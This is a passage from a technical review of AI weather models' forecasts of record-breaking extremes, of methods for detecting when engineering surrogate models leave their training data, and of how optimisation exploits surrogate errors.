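The growing advantage for heat is partly due to a weakness of IFS-ENS, which predicted heat records of depth 2 about eight times too often. Most of WeatherNext 2's gain also came from cases without a record, which supplied about 99% of its improvement for heat at the old record, two days ahead. Only 28 heat cases reached a depth of 2, and on those WeatherNext 2's overall forecast was 18% worse than that of IFS-ENS. The heat results are therefore clearer evidence of better control of false alarms than of better prediction of the deepest records. The evidence for cold is more direct.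 In the 203 cases that reached a depth of 2, all four AI models scored better than IFS-ENS, and WeatherNext 2 cut the score by about half.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, studied heat in 2022 on a finer grid. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble IFS-ENS, and an operational version of GenCast scored 21% better. A standard statistical correction of IFS-ENS, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, improved its score by 14%. Simple biases in IFS-ENS may therefore account for part of the AI models' advantage, but not all of it.

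Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 IFS-ENS forecasts. The range was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9% to 16% for the corrected IFS-ENS. London set one of these records on 19 July 2022. The temperature exceeded every IFS-ENS forecast made 36 and 12 hours before, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the record.

### Weaker results for wind

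The AI models' advantage was less consistent for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that in two-day forecasts, three of the models scored 16% to 19% better than IFS-ENS at the old record, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast, so its result is weak evidence about the full model. In ten-day forecasts at a depth of 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were each about 5% worse than IFS-ENS. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat IFS-ENS at every depth and lead time.

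Neural models show a similar weakness with tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than IFS-ENS did. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed below 10%.

Part of this weakness may come from the training data, since ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Further training on more detailed data did not remove the bias from FGN and GenCast, but better data may still help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also learned from a global database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were about as accurate as those that leading operational models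 issued a day or more later. This shows that AI models can avoid underestimating peak winds, but it does not test them on storms stronger than any in the database.

### Rankings that change with the reference data

Researchers have no perfect record of the weather to score forecasts against. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring AI models against ERA5, and scoring HRES against HRES-fc0, the atmospheric state from which its own forecasts start. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of forecasts two days ahead, for cases that were records in ERA5.

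| | HRES, scored against ERA5 | GraphCast, scored against ERA5 | HRES, scored against HRES-fc0 | GraphCast, scored against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, the model whose own data is closest to the reference performs better. The usual practice favours HRES, comparing its 0.87 for heat with GraphCast's 1.42. The rankings of Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES also reversed when the reference changed.

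For wind, HRES was more accurate against either reference, which fits the view that the AI models have a real weakness there. But HRES predicted 4,438 wind records, while ERA5 contained 2,676, and about three quarters of those predicted did not occur in ERA5. Scoring only the records that occurred leaves out these false alarms. When HRES and an AI model both predicted a wind record, the AI model was more accurate against ERA5, but the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

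Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast with further training on HRES-fc0, and scored both it and HRES against HRES-fc0. HRES was still more accurate on records, even though the extra training data included the test year. HRES may benefit from sharing a physics-based model with the reference, but deterministic AI models probably do have a weakness on records that scoring doesn't fully explain.

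The probabilistic comparison also depends on the reference. Wessel and colleagues used models further trained on HRES-fc0 and scored them mainly against it. When they were scored against ERA5, their advantage over IFS-ENS shrank, and at some lead times IFS-ENS had the better Brier score for records. The two references even differ in which records they contain. For 2022, ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records and HRES-fc0 about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both.

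To resolve this, Wessel and colleagues used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again predicted heat records better than IFS-ENS, by 7% to 10% at a lead time of 72 hours and 16% to 19% at 84 hours. This is the best evidence for the AI models, because none of them trained directly on the station readings. They still have much room for improvement, since about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for IFS-ENS.

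### Records that resemble events elsewhere

A local record may still be within a model's training domain. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but such temperatures are common in southern Spain. A global model's training data include many examples of them, and the model may represent the British heatwave much like the Spanish ones. Success on local records may therefore show only that the model can apply what it learned from one region to another region.

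The cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this explanation. They also trained models on data that left out strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. These models predicted Category 5 storms in the ocean with the missing storms much better than the models trained without any strong tropical storms. For 3 of 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the model trained on the full data.

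Training on strong storms helped the models predict other strong storms only when the physics was similar. All the training sets kept strong storms from outside the tropics, many with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the models predict strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, whereas storms at higher latitudes draw it mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses.

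*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 millimetres. GraphCast predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more, so the amount was new only for Dubai.

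To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the researchers briefly retrained it on altered data, in which similar storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 millimetres in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well. This shows that data from other regions affected the forecast for Dubai. The result is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data contained false rainfall totals for storms that had brought more than 30 millimetres, and even a model capable of extrapolation would have learned the false limit. Removing those storms from the data would have been a fairer test.

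Some forecasts of extreme events fall short for reasons other than a failure to extrapolate. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres for five storms that brought about 90 to 100, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. For Dubai, FuXi predicted about 25 millimetres five days ahead but 44 one day ahead. The later forecast was well above the local record, so a cap at that record cannot explain the lower forecast made earlier. The researchers attribute much of the difference to smoothing, which removes small, intense features from FuXi's forecasts as the lead time grows.

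### What a decisive test would withhold

In a decisive test, researchers would remove from the training data every event of one kind above a chosen strength, anywhere in the world. They would then train a probabilistic model from scratch and test it on events above that strength. The cyclone experiment withheld the right events but used a deterministic model, while the two studies of 2022 used probabilistic models without withholding any events. Physics World reports that Zhang and colleagues are now testing probabilistic models on record-breaking events. Unless they also retrain the models without similar events, the models could still succeed by applying what they learned from other regions.

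The test would need the controls from the cyclone experiment, with one model trained after removing data at random and another after removing strong events from a single region. Repeating the test with several limits on the strength of training events would measure how far beyond the strongest remaining event the model can predict. Scores should cover all cases, including those without an extreme event, and use station readings where possible. Real events of this strength are rare, but physics-based simulations could supply more.

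If a probabilistic model still gave realistic probabilities to events stronger than any in its training data, averaging and scoring would better explain the earlier failures. If its forecasts stopped near the strongest event left in the training data, as FourCastNet's did, the problem would be the limit on what the network can learn from weaker events. Generating more possible futures would not fix that, but new training cases might. Both Zhang and colleagues and the Dubai study suggest using a physics-based model to simulate extreme events missing from the historical record and adding them to the training data.

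## Whether a model can tell that it has left its training data

The FourCastNet models trained without strong tropical cyclones gave no sign that their forecasts of such storms were wrong. An engineer using a surrogate needs a warning in cases like this, and a retraining loop needs a similar signal to choose which cases to check. Some available signals measure how much a case differs from the training data, and others measure symptoms of a bad prediction. None measures the error itself, which is unknown until the checker has run.

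### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble usually consists of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If M networks predict f₁, …, f_M for a case and the average prediction is f̄, their disagreement is

σ = √[ (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² ].

Near the training data, all the networks have to match the same answers, so σ is small. Elsewhere, the data don't force their predictions to agree, and they often differ.

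The members of an ensemble can also share an error. Each prediction can be written as fᵢ = y + b + eᵢ, where y is the true value, b is the shared error, and the remainders eᵢ average to zero across the members. The average prediction is then wrong by b, but the standard deviation σ of the predictions depends only on the eᵢ. If a car's drag coefficient is 0.30 and five surrogate models predict 0.248, 0.249, 0.250, 0.251 and 0.252, σ is 0.0014, while the error of their average is 0.05, about 35 times as large. Adding more members of the same kind would give a better estimate of the spread but would not reveal b.

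Members of an ensemble share an error when they share its cause, such as a gap in the data or a type of network that extrapolates in straight lines. When Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on the target 1/r², the members' disagreement at unfamiliar distances was only 9% of the ensemble's error, because they all extrapolated in much the same direction. Mixing different types of model helps if the model type causes the error, but it did not help with hydrogen and fluorine compounds, whose energies both neural networks and tree models overestimated.

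### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process, the kind of model that SafeOpt uses, calculates its own uncertainty. It starts from an assumed similarity k(x, x′) between the values at any two cases, which normally falls with the distance between them. Without measurement noise, the variance at a new case x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k,

where the vector k lists the similarities between x and the training cases, and the matrix K those among the training cases. With a single training case at distance d and the most common similarity function, this becomes 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), as a fraction of the variance before any data. The length scale ℓ expresses how far apart two cases can be and still have related values.

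At d = 1, the standard deviation is 0.80 if ℓ is 1 but 0.10 if ℓ is 10. The formula does not include the training answers, although engineers normally use them to choose ℓ. The variance therefore measures distance from the data, scaled by an assumption about how fast the quantity changes. If the quantity changes faster in a new region than in the training domain, the stated uncertainty there will be too small.

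### Distance and density in the representation

Engineers can also measure distance directly, either between the inputs or between a network's internal representations of them. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the training data vary:

D = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ],

where z is the new case, μ the average training case and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together.

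Suppose a representation has two numbers, a car's length and height, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Long cars in the training set tend to be low, with a correlation of −0.9 between length and height. For a car with scaled length a and scaled height b, D² is then (a² + 1.8ab + b²)/0.19.

| | Length | Height | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
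| Long, low car | 2 | −2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Long, tall car | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| Medium car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary distance doesn't distinguish between the first two cars, but the Mahalanobis distance is larger for the one with the unfamiliar combination. The last row shows a weakness that the Mahalanobis distance shares with the convex hull. A medium car gets the lowest possible distance even if the training set contains only long, low cars and short, tall ones.

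A density estimate, such as the one Li and colleagues used for crystals, would flag the medium car because it counts nearby training cases. In many dimensions, however, almost every case has few neighbours, so researchers usually compress the representation first, which may remove relevant differences.

Neither measure can detect a change in the relation between input and answer. For example, distance to the nearest training shape did not indicate the large drag errors on the road cars from DrivAerNet++. An ensemble has the same problem, because all its members have learned the old relation.

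### Local smoothness

Many of the quantities that solvers compute vary gradually with the design, so a prediction that jumps when the design barely changes is suspect. *SmOOD* (Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to aircraft design. It makes small random changes Δx to a design x and records the average and variance of the change in the network's prediction, |f(x + Δx) − f(x)|, along with two similar statistics for the network's derivatives. A classifier then learns from held-out designs which values of these four statistics go with large errors.

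The method was tested on networks that predict an aircraft's maximum take-off weight, time to climb and required runway length, each from 15 design variables. The study used 2,259 designs for training and 1,960 for testing. A prediction counted as bad if its error exceeded a limit derived from the errors on held-out designs. The approximate counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

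| Predicted quantity | Bad predictions | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 23 | 21 | 2 | 8 |
| Time to climb | 103 | 96 | 7 | 41 |
| Runway length | 22 | 16 | 6 | 5 |

Sending the flagged designs to the solver cut the overall error by 47%, 45% and 12% respectively. This took 2 to 13 minutes, compared with three hours to simulate every design. Gaussian processes trained on the same data were a poor alternative because their uncertainty estimates were typically lower for the designs they predicted badly than for the rest.

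The test designs came from the same sampling plan as the training designs, so the result concerns difficult spots within the training domain, although Ben Braiek and colleagues call the bad predictions out-of-distribution. Smoothness can be misleading far outside that domain, because a ReLU network that continues in a straight line responds to small input changes as steadily there as near the data, however wrong its predictions are.

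### Violated physical equations

If a surrogate predicts several quantities that a physical law connects, engineers can check whether its predictions obey the law. Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, did this for frequency-selective surfaces, patterned metal sheets that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Their network predicts the transmitted wave T and the reflected wave R as complex numbers. Since the electromagnetic field must be continuous across the sheet, the true values satisfy 1 + Re(R) = Re(T) and Im(R) = Im(T). The warning signal is the total violation,

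|Re(T) − Re(R) − 1| + |Im(T) − Im(R)|.

On 1,000 held-out designs, the rank correlation between the physics signal and the error was between 0.53 and 0.75, depending on the part of the output. An ensemble did about equally well, at 0.54 to 0.75, but needed ten networks instead of one. The physics signal misses errors that cancel. For example, if the predictions for Re(T) and Re(R) are both 0.1 too high, the equation still holds exactly. This method can't check a surrogate that outputs only a drag coefficient, but it could check whether one that predicts the whole airflow conserves mass.

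Xue and colleagues then searched for surfaces that block a chosen frequency band (band-stop) or let only that band through (band-pass). There are about 35 trillion possible patterns, of which they had simulated 10,000. The table shows how many of 100 searches found a design that came close enough to the target when simulated.

| Search method | Band-stop | Band-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search using the surrogate | 10 | 0 |
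| The same, without attraction to a shared best design | 28 | 99 |
| Physics signal with solver checks during the search | 45 | 100 |
| Ensemble signal with solver checks during the search | 52 | 100 |
| Solver for every candidate | 79 | 100 |

For the band-pass target, nearly all the improvement came from removing a step that drew every candidate towards the design with the best prediction so far, a change that uses no uncertainty signal. For the harder band-stop target, the signals and solver checks together raised the success rate from 28% to about 50%, but the experiment does not separate their effects. How the signals steered the search is also unclear, because the text describes moving towards high uncertainty while the pseudocode keeps the design with the lower value. The difference between the two signals was not statistically significant. A search took 158 seconds with the physics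 signal, 444 with the other signal, and 1,419 when using the solver for every candidate.

### Five methods on one flow surrogate

*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) compares five signals that a model has left its training data, using a surrogate for the molecular part of a flow simulation. In the surrogate, an autoencoder compresses the velocity field into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts how those numbers change over time. The training data came from the flow behind a cylinder, where vortices break away regularly. The test data came from a calmer region of the same flow, from Couette flow (flow between two parallel plates), and from random numbers.

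The comparison included an ensemble, a Gaussian process and three methods that get an uncertainty from a single trained network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units and measures how much the prediction changes. The Laplace approximation estimates which other weights would fit the data almost as well. Evidential learning trains the network to output its own uncertainty. The AUC score is the chance that a random new case gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

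| Method | Calmer region | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autoencoder alone** | | | |
| Ensemble | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evidential learning | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.49 | 0.004 | 0.68 |
| **Full surrogate** | | | |
| Ensemble | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
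| Evidential learning | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The Laplace approximation rated almost every case of Couette flow as more familiar than the flow the surrogate was trained on, which is consistent with the score of about 0.04 given in the text. The ensemble had been one of the best methods, but did little better than chance in the full surrogate. Ebert and colleagues think this happened because they trained all the second networks on the output of a single autoencoder and then paired them with different autoencoders, so the members disagreed because their parts did not match. Training each pair together might restore the ensemble's ability to detect unfamiliar flows.

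The Gaussian process scored perfectly partly because the researchers had tuned its settings to separate these same test sets from the familiar data. Each dataset also had only five simulation runs. More importantly, flagging any case from a new flow counted as a correct detection, even if the surrogate predicted that case well. The Gaussian process assigned higher uncertainty to Couette flow than to random numbers, and Ebert and colleagues note that such a method may flag flows that the surrogate handles well. An engineer who acted on those flags would run the solver unnecessarily.

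### Distant cases that the data can answer

Rocha and colleagues constructed an example in which a point's distance from the training data does not determine whether those data contain its answer. The target was again sin(x² + y²), with training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, and the formula search had recovered it exactly. The sine repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π, or about 6.28, and the training data cover values of x² + y² from 1 to 4.84. At distance 2.8, x² + y² is 7.84. Subtracting one period gives 1.56, which lies in the covered range, so the training data contain the answer. At distance 2.4, x² + y² is 5.76, and no whole number of periods brings it into that range.

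By this test, 56.3% of the queries at distances of 2.2 to 4 were answerable. Answerable queries were on average further from the nearest training point than the others (1.16 versus 0.82), and the six networks in an ensemble disagreed more on them (0.78 versus 0.57). Both signals were therefore higher on the queries where they should have been lower. The ensemble's average error was 4.43 on answerable queries and 4.21 on the rest, although the true value always lies between −1 and 1. The networks' disagreement was only about a quarter of the ensemble's error.

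Whether the ranking is backwards depends on who is using it. A high distance was a false alarm for someone who had the formula, but a correct warning for someone relying on the networks, which were badly wrong on both groups and slightly worse on the group with the higher signals. For engineers, the more worrying result is that the networks' disagreement was so much smaller than their error.

The example proves that distance from the training data alone cannot show whether the data determine an answer, but it does not show how often this matters. The target had two inputs, no noise and an exact period, and the search included the right operation. Drag, by contrast, does not repeat as a car gets longer. The reactor surrogate, which stayed accurate at unfamiliar temperatures, is a more realistic parallel. Engineers needed the equations there too, to know which distance mattered.

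### Conformal prediction

Unlike these signals, conformal prediction bounds the error with a known probability, and it works for any model. Engineers set aside n calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. They compute the model's absolute error on each case and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, they take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as q and report the prediction ± q.

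With 99 calibration cases, q is the 90th smallest error. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which means at most q. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its intervals will be wide. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so the intervals could cover every ordinary car and miss every unusual one, as long as unusual cars make up no more than a tenth of the cases.

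The argument fails when the new cases are chosen using the model. Designs that an optimiser picks for their low predicted drag are not a random draw from the source of the calibration cases, and they also depend on the training data through the model. Their errors may be mostly large, in which case fewer than 90% of the intervals contain the true value.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, corrected this by giving each case the weight

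w(x) = p_design(x) / p_train(x),

the probability that the design procedure proposes x divided by the probability that x occurs in the training data. Calibration errors on cases that resemble the proposed designs then count for more. Engineers can often calculate or estimate both probabilities, because they control the design procedure and often know how the training cases were generated. The full method also allows for the fact that different training data would have led to different designs, which requires training many models. Setting calibration cases aside avoids this cost.

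The new design also receives a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. Suppose the 99 calibration cases each have weight 1. If the new design has a weight above 11, it holds more than 10% of the total weight, so its 90% interval is infinite, which indicates that there is too little data to bound the error for that design.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested this on 8,192 fluorescent protein variants whose brightness had been measured. The intervals were meant to contain the measured value in 90% of trials, and did so in about 90% to 92%. When optimisation was strong and training examples were few, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness and were useless. In a second test, on shell proteins of viruses used in gene therapy, almost no intervals were infinite under mild optimisation, but more than 17% were infinite at the strongest setting.

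The guarantee requires that the relation between input and answer stays the same, and that every proposed design had some chance of appearing in the training data. It therefore covers rare cases but not cases outside the support of the training distribution. If the training set came from a generator that never produces cars longer than 5 metres, the guarantee does not apply to a longer car.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extended the correction to many rounds of proposing, checking and retraining in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. In their experiments, earlier conformal methods fell below the target, while the extended method met it over 10 rounds of protein design and 70 rounds of choosing uncertain cases to label. Exact weights require too much computation after a few rounds, so they used approximations based on the last few rounds. Some intervals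 were again infinite, but limiting how far each round could move from the existing data kept them finite.

Even these intervals lose their guarantee if engineers use them to decide how to choose the next designs, since that choice again depends on the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore controls the choice directly. It starts from a procedure known to be safe, such as one that proposes only slight variations on proteins that can be made. An optimised procedure may then propose a design with at most β times the probability that the safe one gives it, apart from a rescaling. Data from the safe procedure determine how large β can be while the expected rate of violations, such as proteins that cannot be made, stays below a chosen limit. In the paper's protein experiments, a moderate limit also led to better designs because fewer tests were wasted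 on proteins that could not be made. The guarantee covers the average rate of violations, so it does not certify any single design.

### Missed failures and needless checks

How good a warning must be depends on the costs of a missed failure and a needless check. If a check costs c, a missed failure costs C and the probability of failure is p, checking is worthwhile when p × C is greater than c. When a failure costs a hundred times as much as a solver run, any case with more than a 1% chance of failure is worth checking. To apply this rule, an engineer needs a signal that can be converted into a probability of failure, not just a ranking of cases.

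Failures are often rare, so even a good signal can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates have bad predictions, and a signal catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the good ones. Of the 585 cases it flags, 495 are false alarms. This is still a large gain for a retraining loop, because checking 585 cases at random would find only about 6 bad predictions. Xue and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which re-simulating the 10% of designs with the highest uncertainty cut the largest error by 50% to 60%, while re-simulating random designs made almost no difference.

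A designer has more reason to worry about the 10 failures that the signal missed, because the company may build one of those designs. Running the solver on the final design removes that risk to the extent that the solver is accurate, and costs far less than a prototype. It does not recover good designs that the surrogate wrongly rejected.

A loop that checks only flagged cases can similarly miss errors that all of an ensemble's members share. The members' disagreement stays low in those regions, so the loop never checks them and retraining never corrects the errors. Engineers can guard against this by also checking some randomly chosen unflagged cases. If 60 such checks find no failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged cases are failures. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 checks with no failure, and engineers would have to start again whenever the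 loop moved to a new kind of design.

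## Why searching for the best design finds the model's errors

Random checks show how often a surrogate fails on typical designs, but an optimiser picks the design with the best prediction out of thousands. That prediction can be best because the design is good, or because the surrogate's error makes the design look better than it is. A surrogate with small errors on average can therefore be badly wrong about the design that a search returns.

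### The best of many uncertain predictions

Suppose 1,000 designs all have the same true score, where higher is better. Suppose also that the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the design with the highest prediction looks about 6.5 points better than it is. The surrogate's prediction for a design chosen before seeing the predictions is right on average, so the overestimate comes entirely from picking the highest one.

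| Designs compared | Average exaggeration of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 30 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 points |

In practice, a surrogate's errors are rarely independent, because it usually makes similar errors on similar designs. A thousand small variations on one car therefore behave like a much smaller number of separate designs, which reduces how much the surrogate exaggerates the performance of the one chosen. An error that is the same for every design doesn't affect the choice, because it doesn't change their ranking.

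Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and studied it in business decisions, where analysts rank options by their estimated value. They showed that it arises even if every estimate is unbiased. Call the option with the highest estimate s and the truly best option b. The estimate for s is at least as high as the estimate for b, which on average equals b's true value, and b's true value is at least as high as that of s. On average, then,

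estimate of s ≥ true value of b ≥ true value of s.

In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, a decision maker has three options and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall decreases as the true values move apart, because a clearly better option is likely to be chosen even if its estimate isn't too high. With true values 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, although the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With true values 3 apart, it is 0.07. Smith and Winkler first printed 0.22 for true values 1 apart, but reported in a 2007 correction that the shortfall decreases more slowly.

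Because the 1,000 designs are equally good, choosing the one with the most favorable error doesn't leave the company with a worse design, though the design will fall short of the performance the company promised.

### A few unfamiliar designs among many familiar ones

The choice of design itself gets worse when some predictions are much less accurate than others. Suppose that 990 designs lie inside the training domain, where the standard deviation of the error is 1 point, and 10 lie outside it, where the standard deviation is 10 points. All of them are still equally good. The best-looking of the 990 seems about 3.2 points better than it is. Each of the 10 outside the domain has a 37% chance of looking even better, so the chance that none of them does is about 0.63¹⁰, or 1%. The search therefore picks one of those 10 about 99% of the time, and on average that design seems about 15 points better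 than it is.

If the ten unfamiliar designs are actually 10 points worse than the rest, the model still ranks one of them first about 60% of the time. The company would then build a design 10 points worse than almost any it could have picked at random.

This example fixes the number of unfamiliar designs in advance, but many optimisers generate their own candidates and move towards designs the surrogate predicts to be good. Where a ReLU surrogate's predictions follow a sloping line outside its data, they have no minimum, so an optimiser looking for low drag follows the line down until it reaches a limit an engineer has set. The optimiser turns back where the surrogate wrongly predicts rising drag, so it tends to leave the training domain in directions where the surrogate underestimates drag.

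Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the decision maker believed beforehand. In the simplest case,

adjusted score = m + s²/(s² + σ²) × (predicted score − m),

where m is the average true score expected before any modelling, s is the expected spread of true scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the surrogate's error. With m = 0 and s = 2, a familiar design with a predicted score of 3.2 and σ = 1 keeps 80% of it, or 2.6. An unfamiliar design with a predicted score of 15 and σ = 10 keeps only 4%, or 0.6, and drops behind the familiar one.

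If σ were the same for all designs, the correction would lower the scores without changing their order. The correction improves the choice of design only if engineers know which predictions are less accurate, but an ensemble whose members share an error underestimates σ.

### Searches that the simulator did not confirm

In *EngiBench*, a collection of design problems with simulators attached, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) tested surrogate-based search on a power converter, a circuit that turns one steady voltage into another. The search could adjust ten parameters, including the sizes of six capacitors and three inductors. Its two goals were to bring the ratio of output to input voltage close to 0.25 and to keep the ripple, or fluctuation of the output voltage, low. A search with two goals returns a Pareto front, the set of designs for which no available change improves one goal without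 harming the other.

Felten and colleagues trained ensembles of seven networks on almost 10,000 simulated circuits, then used an evolutionary algorithm to compare about 50,000 candidates in each of ten runs. In every run, simulating the selected circuits gave a different front from the one the ensembles had predicted. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two fronts matched, each time with the smallest p-value the test could produce. Averaging seven networks made the predictions steadier but did not remove the error the networks shared.

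The search stayed within the parameter ranges of the training data, and about a third of the simulated circuits had all their capacitors and inductors at the limits of those ranges. Keeping each parameter within its trained range therefore did not prevent the failure. Felten and colleagues attribute it mainly to the ripple, which can change abruptly as diodes and switches turn on or off. Circuits with violent oscillations were also rare in the data. Felten and colleagues add that similar surrogates had matched simulated fronts in turbomachinery, so such surrogates don't always fail. Their test also doesn't separate the effect of selection from the model's ordinary inaccuracy on a quantity that is hard to predict.

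Xue and colleagues' experiments on frequency-selective surfaces come closer to separating the two. Their surrogate's average error on held-out patterns was between 0.02 and 0.03, and the standard search usually ended with a pattern whose predicted response was within 0.05 of the target. If the surrogate had been as accurate on these patterns as on the held-out ones, most of their actual responses would probably have been within 0.1 of the target, the limit for success. But 90% of the band-stop searches and all of the band-pass searches missed that limit, so the surrogate's error on most of the selected patterns must have been at least about twice its held-out average.

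The complete failure on the band-pass target is surprising, because random patterns come close to that target much more often than to the other. Xue and colleagues suggest that the surrogate had become biased towards predicting band-pass responses, even for unfamiliar patterns. An optimiser looking for such a response would then find many patterns that the surrogate wrongly predicts to have one. A search that relies on the surrogate can therefore fail even on a target that is common in the training data and easy to reach in reality.

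In *HFORD*, a 2026 paper on designing inductors and transformers for radar and 5G chips, Song, Wang and colleagues call this problem the "optimization illusion". The surrogate predicts that the design found by the search will match the target almost exactly, but an electromagnetic simulation shows a large mismatch, even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out designs. They expect the illusion especially near the limits of achievable performance, which an optimiser moves towards but randomly sampled training designs rarely reach. They do not measure how often it occurs.

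Their own method partly addresses this through its training data. They choose half of the training designs to fill gaps in the range of performance rather than the range of shapes, so that more examples lie near the limits. In one test, the method designed an inductor in about two minutes, while a genetic algorithm took 29 hours, and the simulated response agreed well with the prediction. The two minutes do not include the time taken to run the 5,000 simulations that supplied the training data.

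### Battery cooling within the trained range

Jeong, Lee and Kang (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels*. Their designs are metal plates with one winding coolant channel. A generative model redraws part of the channel, and a surrogate scores the result on temperature, evenness of temperature and pressure drop. The paper compares a learned method of choosing where to edit with random editing in 120 pairs of designs. In 116 pairs, the design that improved more according to the surrogate also improved more according to CFD.

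The surrogate's errors had little opportunity to affect this search because the learned method set the places to edit in advance, made 20 edits, and tried one new version at each place without comparing scores. The method had learned from the surrogate's scores, so it could still have picked up some of the surrogate's errors, but sixteen tests found no relation between its advantage on a design and the surrogate's error on that design.

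Jeong and colleagues also ran a search that relied much more on the surrogate. It generated eight versions in each of 200 rounds and kept a new version only if its score was the best so far. In one setting, the surrogate's score fell from 1.417 to 0.131 (lower is better). They then ran CFD on 30 designs for each of three edit sizes and confirmed an improvement for the two larger sizes, but the difference for the smallest was not statistically significant. They warn that late rounds push designs towards the edge of the range the surrogate was trained on.

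The surrogate's error was 3.2 to 3.4 times as large outside the trained range of pressure drop as inside it. Jeong and colleagues therefore make staying inside that range a condition for using the surrogate, and advise running CFD again before trusting its rankings of designs outside the range. This rule is easy to apply, but if engineers apply it to the predicted pressure drop, a design with an extreme pressure drop passes whenever the surrogate wrongly predicts a moderate one. A surrogate can also mislead a search inside its trained ranges, as happened with the power converter.

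### Penalties and conservative models

A search can also take the risk of error into account when it ranks designs. Instead of the highest predicted score f(x), it looks for the highest value of

f(x) − κσ(x) − λ‖x − x₀‖².

The first penalty grows with the uncertainty σ, and the second with the distance from a trusted design x₀. The engineer chooses the weights κ and λ. With κ = 2 and λ = 0, the unfamiliar design with a predicted score of 15 and an uncertainty of 10 gets −5. The familiar design with a predicted score of 3.2 and an uncertainty of 1 gets 1.2, so it ranks higher.

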